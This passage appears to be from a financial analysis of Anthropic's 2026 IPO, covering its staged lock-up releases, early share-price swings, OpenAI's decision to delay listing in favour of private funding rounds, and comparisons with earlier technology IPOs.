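The choice of share count also affects how expensive the stock looks. Novaknown writes that on 24 November the company was worth roughly 40 times its sales over the past year, using the $1.5 trillion figure. Counting only existing shares, the multiple was about 29. The true multiple for a buyer is between the two, because some RSUs will lapse when staff leave and people who use their options must pay Anthropic for the shares.

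### When everyone else can sell

The lock-up agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including shares that may come from options, RSUs and notes. Anthropic releases them in stages. The table lists the release dates and amounts from MarketWatch, along with the 1.127 billion shares sold in the IPO.

| Date | Shares released (maximum) | Released so far | Total free to trade | Part of the company |
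|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million | 0.32 billion | 1.44 billion | 10.8% |
| 15 December | 303 million | 0.62 billion | 1.75 billion | 13.1% |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | 0.92 billion | 2.05 billion | 15.3% |
| 19 January | 353 million | 1.27 billion | 2.40 billion | 18.0% |
| 2 February | 353 million | 1.63 billion | 2.75 billion | 20.6% |
| After the annual results | about 1.7 billion | 3.3 billion | 4.5 billion | 33% |

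(The percentages are approximate because some of the released shares don't exist yet.)

The IPO raised money almost entirely for the company, and the founders sold 23.6 million shares in it. By 2 February, within eleven weeks of the IPO, insiders will be allowed to sell up to 1.63 billion shares, nearly 70 times as many. At $83 each, those shares are worth $135 billion, more than Anthropic received from the IPO and the private sale combined.

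The first release was for current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. They could sell up to 10% of the group's total holdings, starting on the first trading day. SpaceX's staff had to wait eight weeks for their first sale.

The releases from 15 December to 2 February include both Class A and Class N shares, so they apparently include some of the suppliers' stock. Novaknown writes that larger holders can start by selling 1.8% of their shares on 15 December. Some holders must be able to sell a larger fraction, because 1.8% of all 15.5 billion locked shares is only 279 million, less than that day's total release.

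The next release comes on the second full trading day after Anthropic reports its 2026 results, when employees can sell another 35%. That would be about 1.1 billion of the 1.7 billion shares. Further releases follow each later set of results, roughly two weeks apart, until no shares remain locked.

The founders can sell up to 29% of their holdings after Anthropic reports its results for the first quarter of 2027, about 180 days after the IPO. Together, the seven could sell roughly 485 million shares, worth $40 billion at the IPO price and about twenty times what they sold in November. Rule 144 would hardly restrict an individual founder, since 29% of each founder's holdings is about 70 million shares and the rule's limit is at least 1% of the Class A shares, or 77 million, every three months.

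For example, a researcher with 100,000 vested shares could sell 10,000 on 19 November. She can sell another 35,000 after the annual results and the remaining 55,000 after later results. Her first 10,000 shares would have brought in $1.1 million at the opening price, but only $740,000 at the lowest price of the following week.

### Eligible shares and actual sales

All of these numbers are upper limits. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, so even if staff had sold all 315 million of theirs, they would have accounted for little more than a third of the trading. The actual figure could be anywhere from zero to that maximum, because ordinary employees and consultants don't have to report their sales. Neither do the banks' clients who bought at $83 and may have sold at the opening.

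Officers and directors have to report their trades, and as of 26 November none of the eight had disclosed a sale on the exchange, according to Novaknown. One director, Chris Liddell, had bought 60,240 shares at the IPO price, for about $5 million.

There are reasons to expect staff to sell a substantial amount. The 315 million shares were worth $26 billion at $83 each, more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's employees had received from all their private sales combined. Many people at Anthropic probably had nearly all their wealth in its stock, and the earlier example of the engineer suggests that someone in this position should sell well over 10%.

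On the other hand, Anthropic's staff had already shown that they were willing to wait. In early 2026 they sold fewer shares than buyers wanted, in a sale that valued the company at $350 billion before new investment. Adjusted for the shares issued to investors since then, the IPO price was roughly three times the price in that sale. Staff who had gained so much by holding may have been in no hurry to sell in November, and a jump in the price could have made them either more or less inclined to do so.

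### How much the staff own

One report before the IPO valued employees' equity at $232 billion, which can be checked against the lock-up terms. EconoTimes reports that, under the 10 November filing, the first release was up to 316 million shares and could not exceed 10% of the group's locked holdings. If 316 million is the full 10%, the group owns about 3.16 billion shares, worth $234 billion at $74, the midpoint of the price range at the time.

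The two figures are within 1% of each other, so the $232 billion is consistent with the filing and probably comes from a similar calculation at the midpoint. At the final IPO price, the same shares were worth $262 billion, nearly twice the value of the seven founders' stakes.

Current employees' personal wealth from these holdings must be far lower than $262 billion, though still enormous for a company founded in 2021. The figure also includes the holdings of former employees, consultants and some directors. The cost of exercising options, unvested RSUs and income tax will all reduce what staff receive, and some employees have pledged part of their equity to charity.

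### What Anthropic considered over the summer

In August, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company was working on a plan to let existing shareholders sell some stock in the IPO and was also considering longer lock-ups than usual. Shareholders who get some cash in the IPO can more easily accept a long wait to sell the rest of their shares.

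Anthropic adopted a narrow version of the first idea, letting only its founders sell in the IPO. Employees got their early cash through the first-day release, which was riskier for them than selling in the offering because they had to accept the market price instead of a fixed $83. This arrangement was better for the company's finances in one respect, because investors in the IPO bought nearly all their shares from Anthropic and employees had to find other buyers.

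Anthropic's lock-ups are longer than usual for some shareholders. The founders can sell less than a third of their shares after the usual 180 days or so, and releases for other holders continue for around a year. But the schedule also frees many shares much sooner than a standard lock-up would.

Other reports that summer suggested that insiders might have to use preset trading plans, which would have spread out their sales. Neither MarketWatch nor Novaknown mentions this requirement in its account of the final lock-up terms, so Anthropic may have decided that staged releases were enough. Its executives can still adopt such plans voluntarily, and most of them probably will before May.

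### The first eleven trading days

| Date | Share price | Compared with $83 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | about $97 | +17% |
| 20 November, close | $88.30 | +6% |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | −1% |
| Week of 23 November, low | $73.85 | −11% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| 3 December, close | about $121 | +46% |
| 4 December, high | $124.17 | +50% |

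(The $88.30 comes from MarketWatch. Zinner gives $88.91 for the same close.)

Anthropic's stock fell below its IPO price in its fourth trading session, whereas SpaceX's took 21 sessions to do so. By then, buyers who had paid $111.50 were down 27%. Technology stocks in general fell that week, and Tangermann also mentions higher-than-expected inflation and new US tariffs.

The underwriters could no longer use the greenshoe to support the price because they had already bought all 147 million shares from Anthropic by 20 November, while the stock was still above $83. They had 30 days to decide. If they had waited a few days and bought the shares on the exchange instead, they might have slowed the fall, but Anthropic would have raised up to $12.2 billion less.

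Investors also had reason to worry about Anthropic's results, which showed an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of this was an accounting charge on convertible notes. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, when it had a net loss of $80 billion. That loss arose because the notes became more valuable as the company did, as had happened with MiniMax's preferred shares. Tangermann mistakenly treats it as evidence that Anthropic was burning through cash.

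The price then recovered quickly. It rose 15.9% on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports. The index company MSCI added Anthropic to its indexes at the close that day, so funds that track them had to buy the stock. Their buying can explain only part of the recovery, because the stock had also gained more than 10% in the previous session.

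On 3 December Anthropic's shares rose another 8.3% to a record close, as 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026) reports. At about $121 a share, the existing shares were worth $1.6 trillion and the fully diluted company nearly $2.2 trillion. Even buyers who had paid the opening price and kept their shares had a gain.

The next morning the stock reached $124.17 and dropped to $114.44 within the first 17 minutes of trading, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. When a stock moves this much, any judgement about the IPO price depends on the day. The $83 price seemed slightly too high on 24 November, but on 3 December Anthropic appeared to have sold its shares for about $43 billion too little.

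### Payment for staff or a burden on new buyers

Michael Kramer, an investor writing for MarketWatch, expects the lock-up releases to lower the share price. More shares for sale normally mean a lower price, and new buyers have to absorb at least some of the 15.5 billion shares under lock-up. If Anthropic disappoints investors, he writes, the reason may be that "there was simply too much of it". The stock's fall in the first week seemed to support him, since up to 315 million staff shares had just come onto the market.

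The same schedule can also be seen as an orderly way to pay people who have waited years for their money. Most releases are small compared with the number of shares already trading. The release on 15 December can increase the number of shares free to trade by at most 21%, and the three after it by 15% to 17% each. By comparison, SpaceX's first release more than doubled its float.

The timing also limits employees' advantage over other investors. They could first sell just after Anthropic had published a long prospectus, when outsiders knew more about the company than ever before. Their next chance to sell follows the annual results. The four share releases in between are less reassuring, because they come before those results and seem to include suppliers, who can see how much computing Anthropic is buying. Insider trading law applies to suppliers too, but it is harder to enforce against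 a large company with several plausible reasons to sell than against someone who sells on a tip.

The December rally weakens Kramer's case but doesn't refute it. The price rose even though staff could sell throughout. But none of the later share releases had happened yet, and buyers may have been paying more partly because so few shares were available. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), a German market report, suggests that Anthropic's entry into the Nasdaq-100 index could push the price up further. Anthropic joins the index on 21 December, six days after the next release, so index funds will be buying at about the time early investors can first sell.

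The release after the annual results will be a harder test because it can add about 1.7 billion shares at once, 62% more than will be free to trade by then. Most of those shares belong to employees who will have been able to sell only their first 10% since November.

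## OpenAI's decision to wait, June to December 2026

OpenAI originally hoped to list before Anthropic. In January 2026 it was preparing for an IPO in the fourth quarter and had begun informal talks with banks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). By early December, Anthropic's shares had been trading for more than two weeks, and OpenAI was still trying to raise private money.

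OpenAI had good reasons not to wait. PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026), an analyst note from the second quarter, is subtitled "The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait" and cites the extra $100 billion that OpenAI had promised to spend with Amazon. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in April that public markets were "much bigger than the private markets" (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). That matters because OpenAI expects to win by having more computing power.

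### From the filing to "not 2026"

On 8 June OpenAI announced that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft S-1. In *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), the company wrote that it had not decided on timing and that it might be a while, because some things it wanted to do, which it didn't name, were "likely easier as a private company".

Less than three weeks later, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027. According to Quartz's (2026) summary of the report, lawyers and bankers had been preparing for a listing as early as the autumn. Advisers told Altman that OpenAI could wait until 2027 and list at a $1 trillion valuation, or list sooner at a lower one. Altman told them he would not accept less than $1 trillion.

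The $1 trillion valuation Altman wanted meant a share price only 17% higher than investors had paid in March, when OpenAI was valued at $852 billion including the new money. Quartz compares the target with $730 billion, the valuation before that money was added, which makes it look more ambitious. If Altman's advisers thought he would have to wait until 2027 to get $1 trillion, they probably doubted that the public would pay much more than the March price.

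Friar told staff on 19 August that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, or sooner if it kept growing fast, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). She called the IPO "another fundraise" and said the $122 billion raised in March gave the company flexibility on timing.

Altman publicly ruled out a 2026 listing on 11 September. "Given everything happening with safety", he told Fortune, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) describes this as the first on-the-record confirmation. That week Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned from Anthropic and written that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

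### Why OpenAI waited

Altman gave safety as the reason for waiting, but that can't be why OpenAI first leaned towards 2027. The New York Times reported in June that OpenAI was leaning that way, and Friar told staff the same in August, both before Coxon resigned. The explanation is also less convincing because Anthropic, the company Coxon left, still listed ten weeks after the resignation.

Safety concerns may still have ruled out listing "sooner". In late September OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not meet the company's internal safety standards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026), a Bloomberg story, mentions this decision and several security incidents involving OpenAI's technology. During an IPO, a company would have had to explain a cancelled product to investors deciding what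 to pay. Altman told Bloomberg TV that he wanted to make such decisions "without the pressure of being a newly public company". Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, considers the safety fears valid but wonders whether it is easier to talk about an apocalyptic future than about present problems.

The valuation fits the June dates much better, since Altman was reportedly holding out for $1 trillion then. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI still chose to wait in September, by which time investors had offered to invest at a valuation of $1.2 trillion. The public might not have paid the price that a few large funds offered, but the original target was no longer obviously unattainable.

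OpenAI's results were another reason to wait, and probably a more important one than Altman's public statements suggest. Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* cites a New York Times report that growing losses and worries about the stock market had led executives to consider a delay. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later admitted that growth had slowed in the first half of 2026 and picked up only after the company released GPT-5.6 Sol in June. An autumn prospectus would have shown a weak half-year and at most one good quarter, while one in spring 2027 can show a much stronger second half.

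The recovery was large. OpenAI had revenue of $2 billion a month in March, or $24 billion a year. It finished September at an annual rate of $50 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited by Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. (Deutscher gives this as a 77% rise over a year, but the March figure suggests that most of it came in a single quarter. OpenAI itself claims growth of more than 70% in the third quarter.)

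SpaceX's falling share price cannot explain the June reports, because the stock did not drop below its IPO price until mid-July. But Dina lists SpaceX's uneven trading among investors' concerns in August, so it may have strengthened OpenAI's existing preference to wait.

Litigation explains even less of OpenAI's decision to wait. Elon Musk had sued to remove Altman and undo the company's conversion to a for-profit business, and losing could have made an IPO impossible for OpenAI. But a judge dismissed the case in May, before OpenAI filed its draft, after a jury found that Musk had sued too late.

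The remaining explanation is that staying private has general advantages, such as not having to publish results every quarter. OpenAI gave a version of this reason on the day it filed, before any of the reported disputes over price, so it did not invent the reason afterwards. But the reason is too vague to test, and it probably doesn't explain the change of plan, since OpenAI presumably already knew about quarterly reports in January, when it was aiming to list in the fourth quarter.

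OpenAI most likely waited because disappointing figures would have held down the price of an autumn IPO, and its March funding meant it could afford to wait. The events of September then gave it another reason that was much easier to state publicly.

### A round in place of an IPO

Within days of Altman's statement, newspapers reported that OpenAI was considering another private round.

| Date in 2026 | Amount | Valuation | First reported by |
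|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September | not stated | about $1.2 trillion, proposed by investors | Financial Times |
| 16 September | not stated | at least $1.5 trillion, wanted by OpenAI | New York Times |
| 30 September | at least $30 billion | about $1.4 trillion before the new money | Bloomberg |
| 30 October | about $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | Financial Times |
| 6 November | $11 billion received | $1.25 trillion | Bloomberg |
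| 1 December | up to $20 billion, deadline extended | $1.25 trillion | Financial Times |

(The reports do not make clear whether the $1.25 trillion includes the new money, but that changes the figure by less than 2%.)

*OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors made the first approach. One person told Bloomberg that a new round might allow OpenAI to list one or two quarters later than planned. Others described the plan as a "bridge round", which keeps a company going until a larger round, and said it would provide capital in place of an IPO.

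Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* that OpenAI wanted to finish raising money before Anthropic listed, and wanted a reserve in case its own 2027 listing slipped. The hurry made sense because many of the same funds were likely to buy shares in both companies, and a fund that had just spent heavily on Anthropic would have less left for OpenAI. Once Anthropic had listed, funds could also see what the market thought a leading AI lab was worth.

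By the end of October OpenAI had cut both targets. EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cites a Financial Times story of 30 October for the change. The next day, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured as First Close Is Expected to Miss* (2026) reported that investors from the United Arab Emirates would anchor the round and that OpenAI might also offer shares to wealthy individuals.

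OpenAI received the $11 billion on 6 November, 13 days before Anthropic's first day of trading. SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX took part, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Both already owned OpenAI shares, so a high price increased the paper value of their holdings. The $1.25 trillion valuation is therefore fairly weak evidence of what an outsider would pay.

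OpenAI had more trouble raising the rest of the money. On 1 December the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. According to the story, as described by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, one financial adviser had not found a single wealthy client interested in the round. The adviser also said there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

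In March, OpenAI announced $122 billion in funding, of which its suppliers Amazon and Nvidia provided $80 billion and other investors $42 billion. Neither Amazon nor Nvidia is among the expected participants that Faisal lists for the new round, so the $11 billion is more fairly compared with the $42 billion than with the full $122 billion.

### A competitor's share price

Private investors usually judge a price partly by what similar companies are worth. Until Anthropic listed in November, it and OpenAI both had valuations negotiated with a few private investors. After that, anyone negotiating with OpenAI could point to Anthropic's market price, which changed constantly as its shares traded.

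To see how much this can matter, suppose investors value OpenAI at the same multiple of revenue as Anthropic. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized, while OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of the quarter. The table uses Anthropic's fully diluted valuation, based on about 18 billion shares.

| Price of Anthropic | Anthropic's value | Multiple of revenue | OpenAI at the same multiple |
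|---|---|---|---|
| Early expectations for the IPO | $2 trillion | 29 | $1.47 trillion |
| IPO price, $83 | $1.49 trillion | 22 | $1.10 trillion |
| Lowest price in November, $73.85 | $1.33 trillion | 20 | $0.98 trillion |
| Close on 3 December, about $121 | $2.18 trillion | 32 | $1.60 trillion |

The first row is close to the $1.4 to $1.5 trillion that OpenAI wanted in September. Reuters reports that investors' expectations for Anthropic then dropped from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, and OpenAI lowered its price at about the same time. By this measure, even $1.25 trillion was too high a valuation for OpenAI on the day Anthropic set its IPO price.

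The calculation also favours OpenAI, because its $50 billion is the rate at the end of the quarter, while Anthropic's $68 billion is an average for the whole quarter, and Anthropic was growing. OpenAI also had a far larger operating loss in the third quarter, about $13.5 billion including the cost of paying staff in shares, compared with Anthropic's $567 million. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) notes that Anthropic's figure comes from a prospectus and OpenAI's from press reports.

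Faisal attributes OpenAI's difficulties partly to Anthropic's lower IPO price. If that was the main cause, within days OpenAI should have found the round much easier to fill, because by 3 December Anthropic was worth more than the $2 trillion investors had once expected. If OpenAI still can't fill the round at $1.25 trillion, its losses are the better explanation.

Extending the deadline also gives investors more time to watch Anthropic's share price, and OpenAI gets nothing in return. The price of OpenAI's round is fixed while Anthropic's changes every day, so an unsure investor can wait, then buy if Anthropic rises and OpenAI starts to look cheap, or decline to invest if Anthropic falls.

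### How much time private money buys

OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to a report by The Information that Radar Digital cites. At the 2027 rate, $11 billion would last a little over three months and $20 billion would last six, which closely matches the "one or two quarters" in Bloomberg's report. The $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep from its IPO and private sale would last OpenAI nearly three years at that rate.

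OpenAI was not about to run out of cash. Its cash balance isn't public, but if it has received all of the March funding and used it to cover this year's losses and the $7 billion August buyback, about $70 billion is left. Adding the $11 billion brings the total to $81 billion, enough for 2027 with about $41 billion left over.

OpenAI expects to spend $121 billion on computing for research in 2028 and to burn through $85 billion that year, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Leaders At Odds Over IPO Plans*. At that rate, the $41 billion would be gone by the middle of the year. These figures are rough and the forecasts will change, especially if OpenAI meets its target of tripling revenue to $105 billion in 2027. It could also borrow. But it would need nearly eight rounds like November's to pay for 2028 alone, and it has promised to buy more than $665 billion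 of chips and data centre capacity over the following years, as The Information reported in July.

For a few months, the private round substitutes for an IPO. It lets OpenAI avoid publishing its accounts in a prospectus, choose its investors, and cancel a model without risking an immediate drop in a publicly traded share price.

Accepting a lower valuation would dilute existing shareholders only slightly more. Selling $20 billion of stock would give new investors about 1.6% of the company at a $1.25 trillion valuation and 2% at $1 trillion. OpenAI's insistence on a high price makes more sense as preparation for the IPO, where it may sell several times as much stock and where the last private price will be widely quoted.

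Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless market sentiment improved. Private investors who fear a lower valuation at listing often ask for an IPO ratchet, as Square's late investors did. The terms of OpenAI's round are not public, so it isn't clear whether they include a ratchet.

### Holders who are still waiting

SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% in June on reports that OpenAI might wait until 2027 to list, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*. SoftBank expected to hold about $65 billion in OpenAI by October, and its shareholders had been betting on an early listing. Shares in Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, which stood to earn fees from the IPO, also slipped. Brian White, a technology banker at Piper Sandler, told Morningstar that other software companies needed OpenAI and Anthropic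 to list first.

A delay of two or three quarters matters less to venture funds, since even the earliest backers' funds generally run until about 2028, but a longer delay would be much more awkward for them.

OpenAI's employees sold about $7 billion of shares in the August buyback, which gave many of them cash. But they sold at the March valuation of $852 billion, a month before investors offered to buy in at a valuation of $1.2 trillion. At the November price, the shares they sold were worth about $10 billion. Because OpenAI was the buyer, the $3 billion difference went, on paper, to the shareholders who kept their stock. OpenAI may not have known the offer was coming, but it knew more about its summer growth than most of the sellers did.

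OpenAI staff who kept their shares have gained on paper but can't sell unless the company organises another tender offer, which it now has to weigh against its need for cash. Anthropic's staff have been able to sell some of their shares on the exchange since 19 November.

### The position in early December

OpenAI has received $11 billion of the $20 billion it wants, and the round is still open. The company expects to list in the first half of 2027. Friar had already told staff in August that the listing would come in 2027, so the latest reports narrow the date without pushing it back. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) nevertheless presents this as a new delay. Brockman said on 4 November that he believed OpenAI would be ready.

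OpenAI has not yet published its S-1, which would make its accounts public. Under the 15-day rule, it would have to publish the filing by about the start of June to list by the end of that month.

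## How much earlier technology firms raised before listing

OpenAI has raised about $191 billion by selling shares before listing, including the $11 billion it received in November. Microsoft had raised $1 million before it went public. The table compares them with seven other companies.

| Company and year of listing | Age | Private money raised | In 2026 dollars | Revenue in last full year | IPO size | Valuation at IPO price | Sold by holders |
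|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 1986 | 11 | $1 million | $4 million | $140 million | $59 million | $0.5 billion | 28% |
| Amazon, 1997 | 3 | $9 million | $19 million | $16 million | $54 million | $0.4 billion | 0% |
| Google, 2004 | 6 | $26 million | $52 million | $1.5 billion | $1.7 billion | $23 billion | 28% |
| Facebook, 2012 | 8 | $2.4 billion | $3.6 billion | $3.7 billion | $16 billion | $81 billion | 57% |
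| Alibaba, 2014 | 15 | $1.1 billion | $1.9 billion | $8.4 billion | $21.8 billion | $168 billion | 62% |
| Uber, 2019 | 10 | $14 billion | $19 billion | $11.3 billion | $8.1 billion | $76 billion | 0% |
| SpaceX, 2026 | 24 | $47 billion | $51 billion | $18.7 billion | $75 billion | $1.77 trillion | 0% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 5 | $141 billion | $142 billion | $4.6 billion | $81.3 billion | $1.11 trillion | 2.4% |
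| OpenAI, not listed | nearly 11 | $191 billion | $193 billion | $35 billion (expected for 2026) | none yet | $1.25 trillion (November round) | none yet |

The IPO sizes exclude the greenshoe, so existing holders account for 28% of the shares sold in Microsoft's IPO here, compared with 26% in the earlier table. The valuations of the listed companies count only existing shares, so Facebook appears at $81 billion rather than the fully diluted $104 billion that newspapers usually gave in 2012. The conversion to 2026 dollars uses American consumer prices and is approximate.

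### What the totals include

The private totals count money that a company received for new shares, or for notes that later became shares. They leave out ordinary loans and tender offers. This is easy for the older companies, which had few investors. David Marquardt's venture firm paid Microsoft $1 million in 1981. Amazon raised about $1 million from Jeff Bezos's family and other individuals, then $8 million from the venture firm Kleiner Perkins. Google raised about $1 million from individuals and $25 million from Kleiner Perkins and Sequoia. (It also made some smaller sales later, which the table omits.)

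Totals for later companies often combine equity and debt. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026) reports that Facebook raised $2.4 billion before its IPO and Uber roughly $20 billion. Facebook's main rounds add up to about $2.1 billion, so its total may include a loan. Uber's total probably includes several billion dollars of debt, since its accounts before the IPO showed about $14 billion of preferred stock, which is the figure used in the table.

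A funding round can also serve the same purpose as a tender offer. In 2023, the payments company Stripe raised $6.5 billion that it said it didn't need, so that employees could cash out and pay their tax bills (Fortune, 2026). A database that counts this money as growth capital would overstate how much funding Stripe needed.

The total for Alibaba, the Chinese online shopping company, is the hardest to calculate. In 2012 it sold about $4.3 billion of new shares and used the money to help buy back half of the stake held by Yahoo, the American internet company. The new investors in effect replaced an old one, so the table leaves this money out and gives a total of $1.1 billion. Including it would raise the total to $5.4 billion. Even the lower figure overstates what Alibaba raised, because part of what Yahoo paid in 2005 went to earlier shareholders.

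SpaceX had raised roughly $10 billion by selling its own shares. The other $37 billion in the table came from xAI's investors before the merger. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports 2025 revenue of $18.67 billion. That figure covers the whole merged business, so the table includes xAI's funding too.

The OpenAI total is the sum of its main rounds. It is consistent with the Inquirer's September figure of more than $180 billion, which predates the latest $11 billion. The total may include money OpenAI has not yet received, a risk Peers pointed out in *OpenAI’s Fundraising; The (Dismal) IPO Class of 2021* when OpenAI completed its March round. The $141 billion for Anthropic is the highest of several estimates. Using the lowest, $118 billion, would not change Anthropic's place in any of the rankings below.

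### Three ways to rank the companies

OpenAI raised the most before listing, even after adjusting for inflation. Anthropic raised about seven times as much as Uber, which had raised far more than any of the earlier companies.

Adjusting these sums for consumer prices is imperfect, because the supply of private capital has grown much faster than prices. The labs' rounds are large relative to that supply too. OpenAI's March round stood at $110 billion when first announced in February. That was more than all American venture-backed companies together raised in any single year from 2015 to 2017, according to *OpenAI Raised 110 Billion Is That Really Venture Capital* (Walker, 2026).

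The ranking changes when the private money is divided by revenue or by the IPO valuation.

| Company | Private money per dollar of revenue | Private money as part of IPO valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $0.01 | 0.2% |
| Google | $0.02 | 0.1% |
| Alibaba | $0.13 | 0.7% |
| Amazon | $0.57 | 2% |
| Facebook | $0.65 | 3% |
| Uber | $1.24 | 19% |
| SpaceX | $2.52 | 3% |
| OpenAI | $5.46 | 15% |
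| Anthropic | $31 | 13% |

Anthropic raised by far the most per dollar of revenue, and Uber raised the most relative to its valuation. Amazon and Facebook were similar on both measures, although Facebook raised nearly 200 times as much in 2026 dollars.

Anthropic's ratio of $31 is high partly because it uses revenue from 2025, which was nearly $4.6 billion according to Almazora (2026), *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. Using the first nine months of 2026 instead, when revenue was about $33 billion, lowers the ratio to $4.25, below OpenAI's. For a company growing this fast, moving the revenue period by a few months can change the ratio more than any difference in how the company spends money.

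The two ratios differ because investors pay very different amounts for a dollar of revenue at different companies. Private money as a share of the valuation equals private money per dollar of revenue divided by the valuation per dollar of revenue. Uber had raised $1.24 per dollar of revenue and was worth $6.70 per dollar, which gives 19%. Anthropic had raised $31 and was worth about $241, which gives 13%. Anthropic's share is lower than Uber's only because its IPO investors expected much more growth.

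That measure is therefore only as reliable as the IPO price. At Anthropic's closing price on 3 December, the 13% falls to 9%. These percentages also don't measure the private investors' stake, because investors who pay a low price early on can own a large part of a company that has raised little.

The table also shows that the recent IPOs raised less, relative to earlier private funding, than the older ones did. Microsoft and Google each received more than 40 times as much from new shares in their IPOs as they had raised before, Amazon six times as much, and Facebook about three times. Uber's IPO brought in less than its private rounds had, and so did Anthropic's, even including the $26 billion from suppliers. SpaceX's IPO raised more than its private rounds, but by a much smaller multiple than in the early cases.

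This is not because recent IPOs have been small. Saudi Aramco's IPO, the largest in the world before SpaceX's, raised $25.6 billion in 2019. SpaceX set out to raise more than all the IPOs of 2024 and 2025 combined, according to Renaissance Capital.

### Who sold in the IPO

Existing holders sold more than half of the shares in Facebook's IPO. The company offered 180,000,000 new shares and its holders offered 241,233,615, or 57.3% of the total (Facebook, 2012). At $38 a share, the company received $6.8 billion and the holders $9.2 billion (Associated Press, 2012). Mark Zuckerberg, the founder, sold 30.2 million shares for $1.15 billion. Accel Partners, an early venture investor, and its partner James Breyer sold 57.7 million shares, worth about $2.2 billion.

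Some insiders sold for reasons other than wanting to get out. According to Facebook's prospectus, Zuckerberg needed most of his proceeds to pay tax on share options. Yahoo, by far the largest seller behind Alibaba's 62%, had agreed two years earlier to sell part of its remaining stake when Alibaba listed.

By comparison, the AI labs' existing shareholders sold almost nothing in the IPOs. SpaceX's shareholders sold no shares, and Anthropic's supplied 2.4% of the original offering. These figures exclude any shares sold in tender offers before the listings or on the exchange afterwards.

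A better comparison adds the shares that lock-ups released in the following three months. Facebook's early investors could sell up to 271 million more shares from 16 August 2012, according to Associated Press (2012). Adding these to the IPO makes 692 million shares, of which holders supplied up to 512 million, or 74%. The same calculation for the labs gives very different results from the IPO alone:

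| Company | Holders' part of the IPO | Holders' part including early releases |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook (to 16 August 2012) | 57% | up to 74% |
| SpaceX (to 10 September 2026) | 0% | up to 71% |
| Anthropic (to 2 February 2027) | 2% | up to 60% |

(The second column includes the greenshoe for SpaceX and Anthropic.)

These are upper limits, and Anthropic's is mostly still in the future. But they suggest that Facebook and the labs differ mainly in when and how insiders may sell, rather than in how much.

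Insiders can get much less for their shares if they wait to sell on the exchange. Facebook's holders sold at $38 in the IPO, nearly twice the price of around $20 when the lock-up began to lift in August.

Founders can also sell long after the lock-up ends. In December 2013, Facebook arranged a second public offering of 70 million shares at $55.05 each (Facebook, 2013). Zuckerberg sold 41.35 million of them for almost $2.3 billion, again largely to pay tax. This was twice what he had received in the IPO, so a table that stops at the IPO leaves out the larger of his two sales.

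Whether existing holders sell any shares in a listing can also depend on how the share price moves. Uber's holders sold nothing in its main offering, but some had agreed to supply the shares for the greenshoe. The price fell below the $45 offer price on the first day, so the underwriters could buy the shares they needed more cheaply on the exchange. If the price had risen, Uber's holders would probably have supplied about 13% of the shares sold in the offering.

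### Money raised after listing

Comparing only private funding is unfair to the labs, because companies that listed early raised much of their growth money when they listed or afterwards. Amazon, the clearest case, raised $9 million privately, $54 million in its IPO and then about $2.3 billion from three bond sales between 1998 and 2000. The internet company AOL bought $100 million of Amazon's shares in 2001. By the time Amazon reported its first annual profit, for 2003, it had raised about $2.4 billion (close to $5 billion in 2026 dollars), some 250 times what it had raised before listing.

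A fairer comparison is how much money each company had used by the time its business began to bring in cash. Amazon's operations began to do so in 2002, after three years of using cash. The company still had $1.3 billion at the end of that year, so it had used about $1.1 billion ($2.2 billion in 2026 dollars) of the $2.4 billion.

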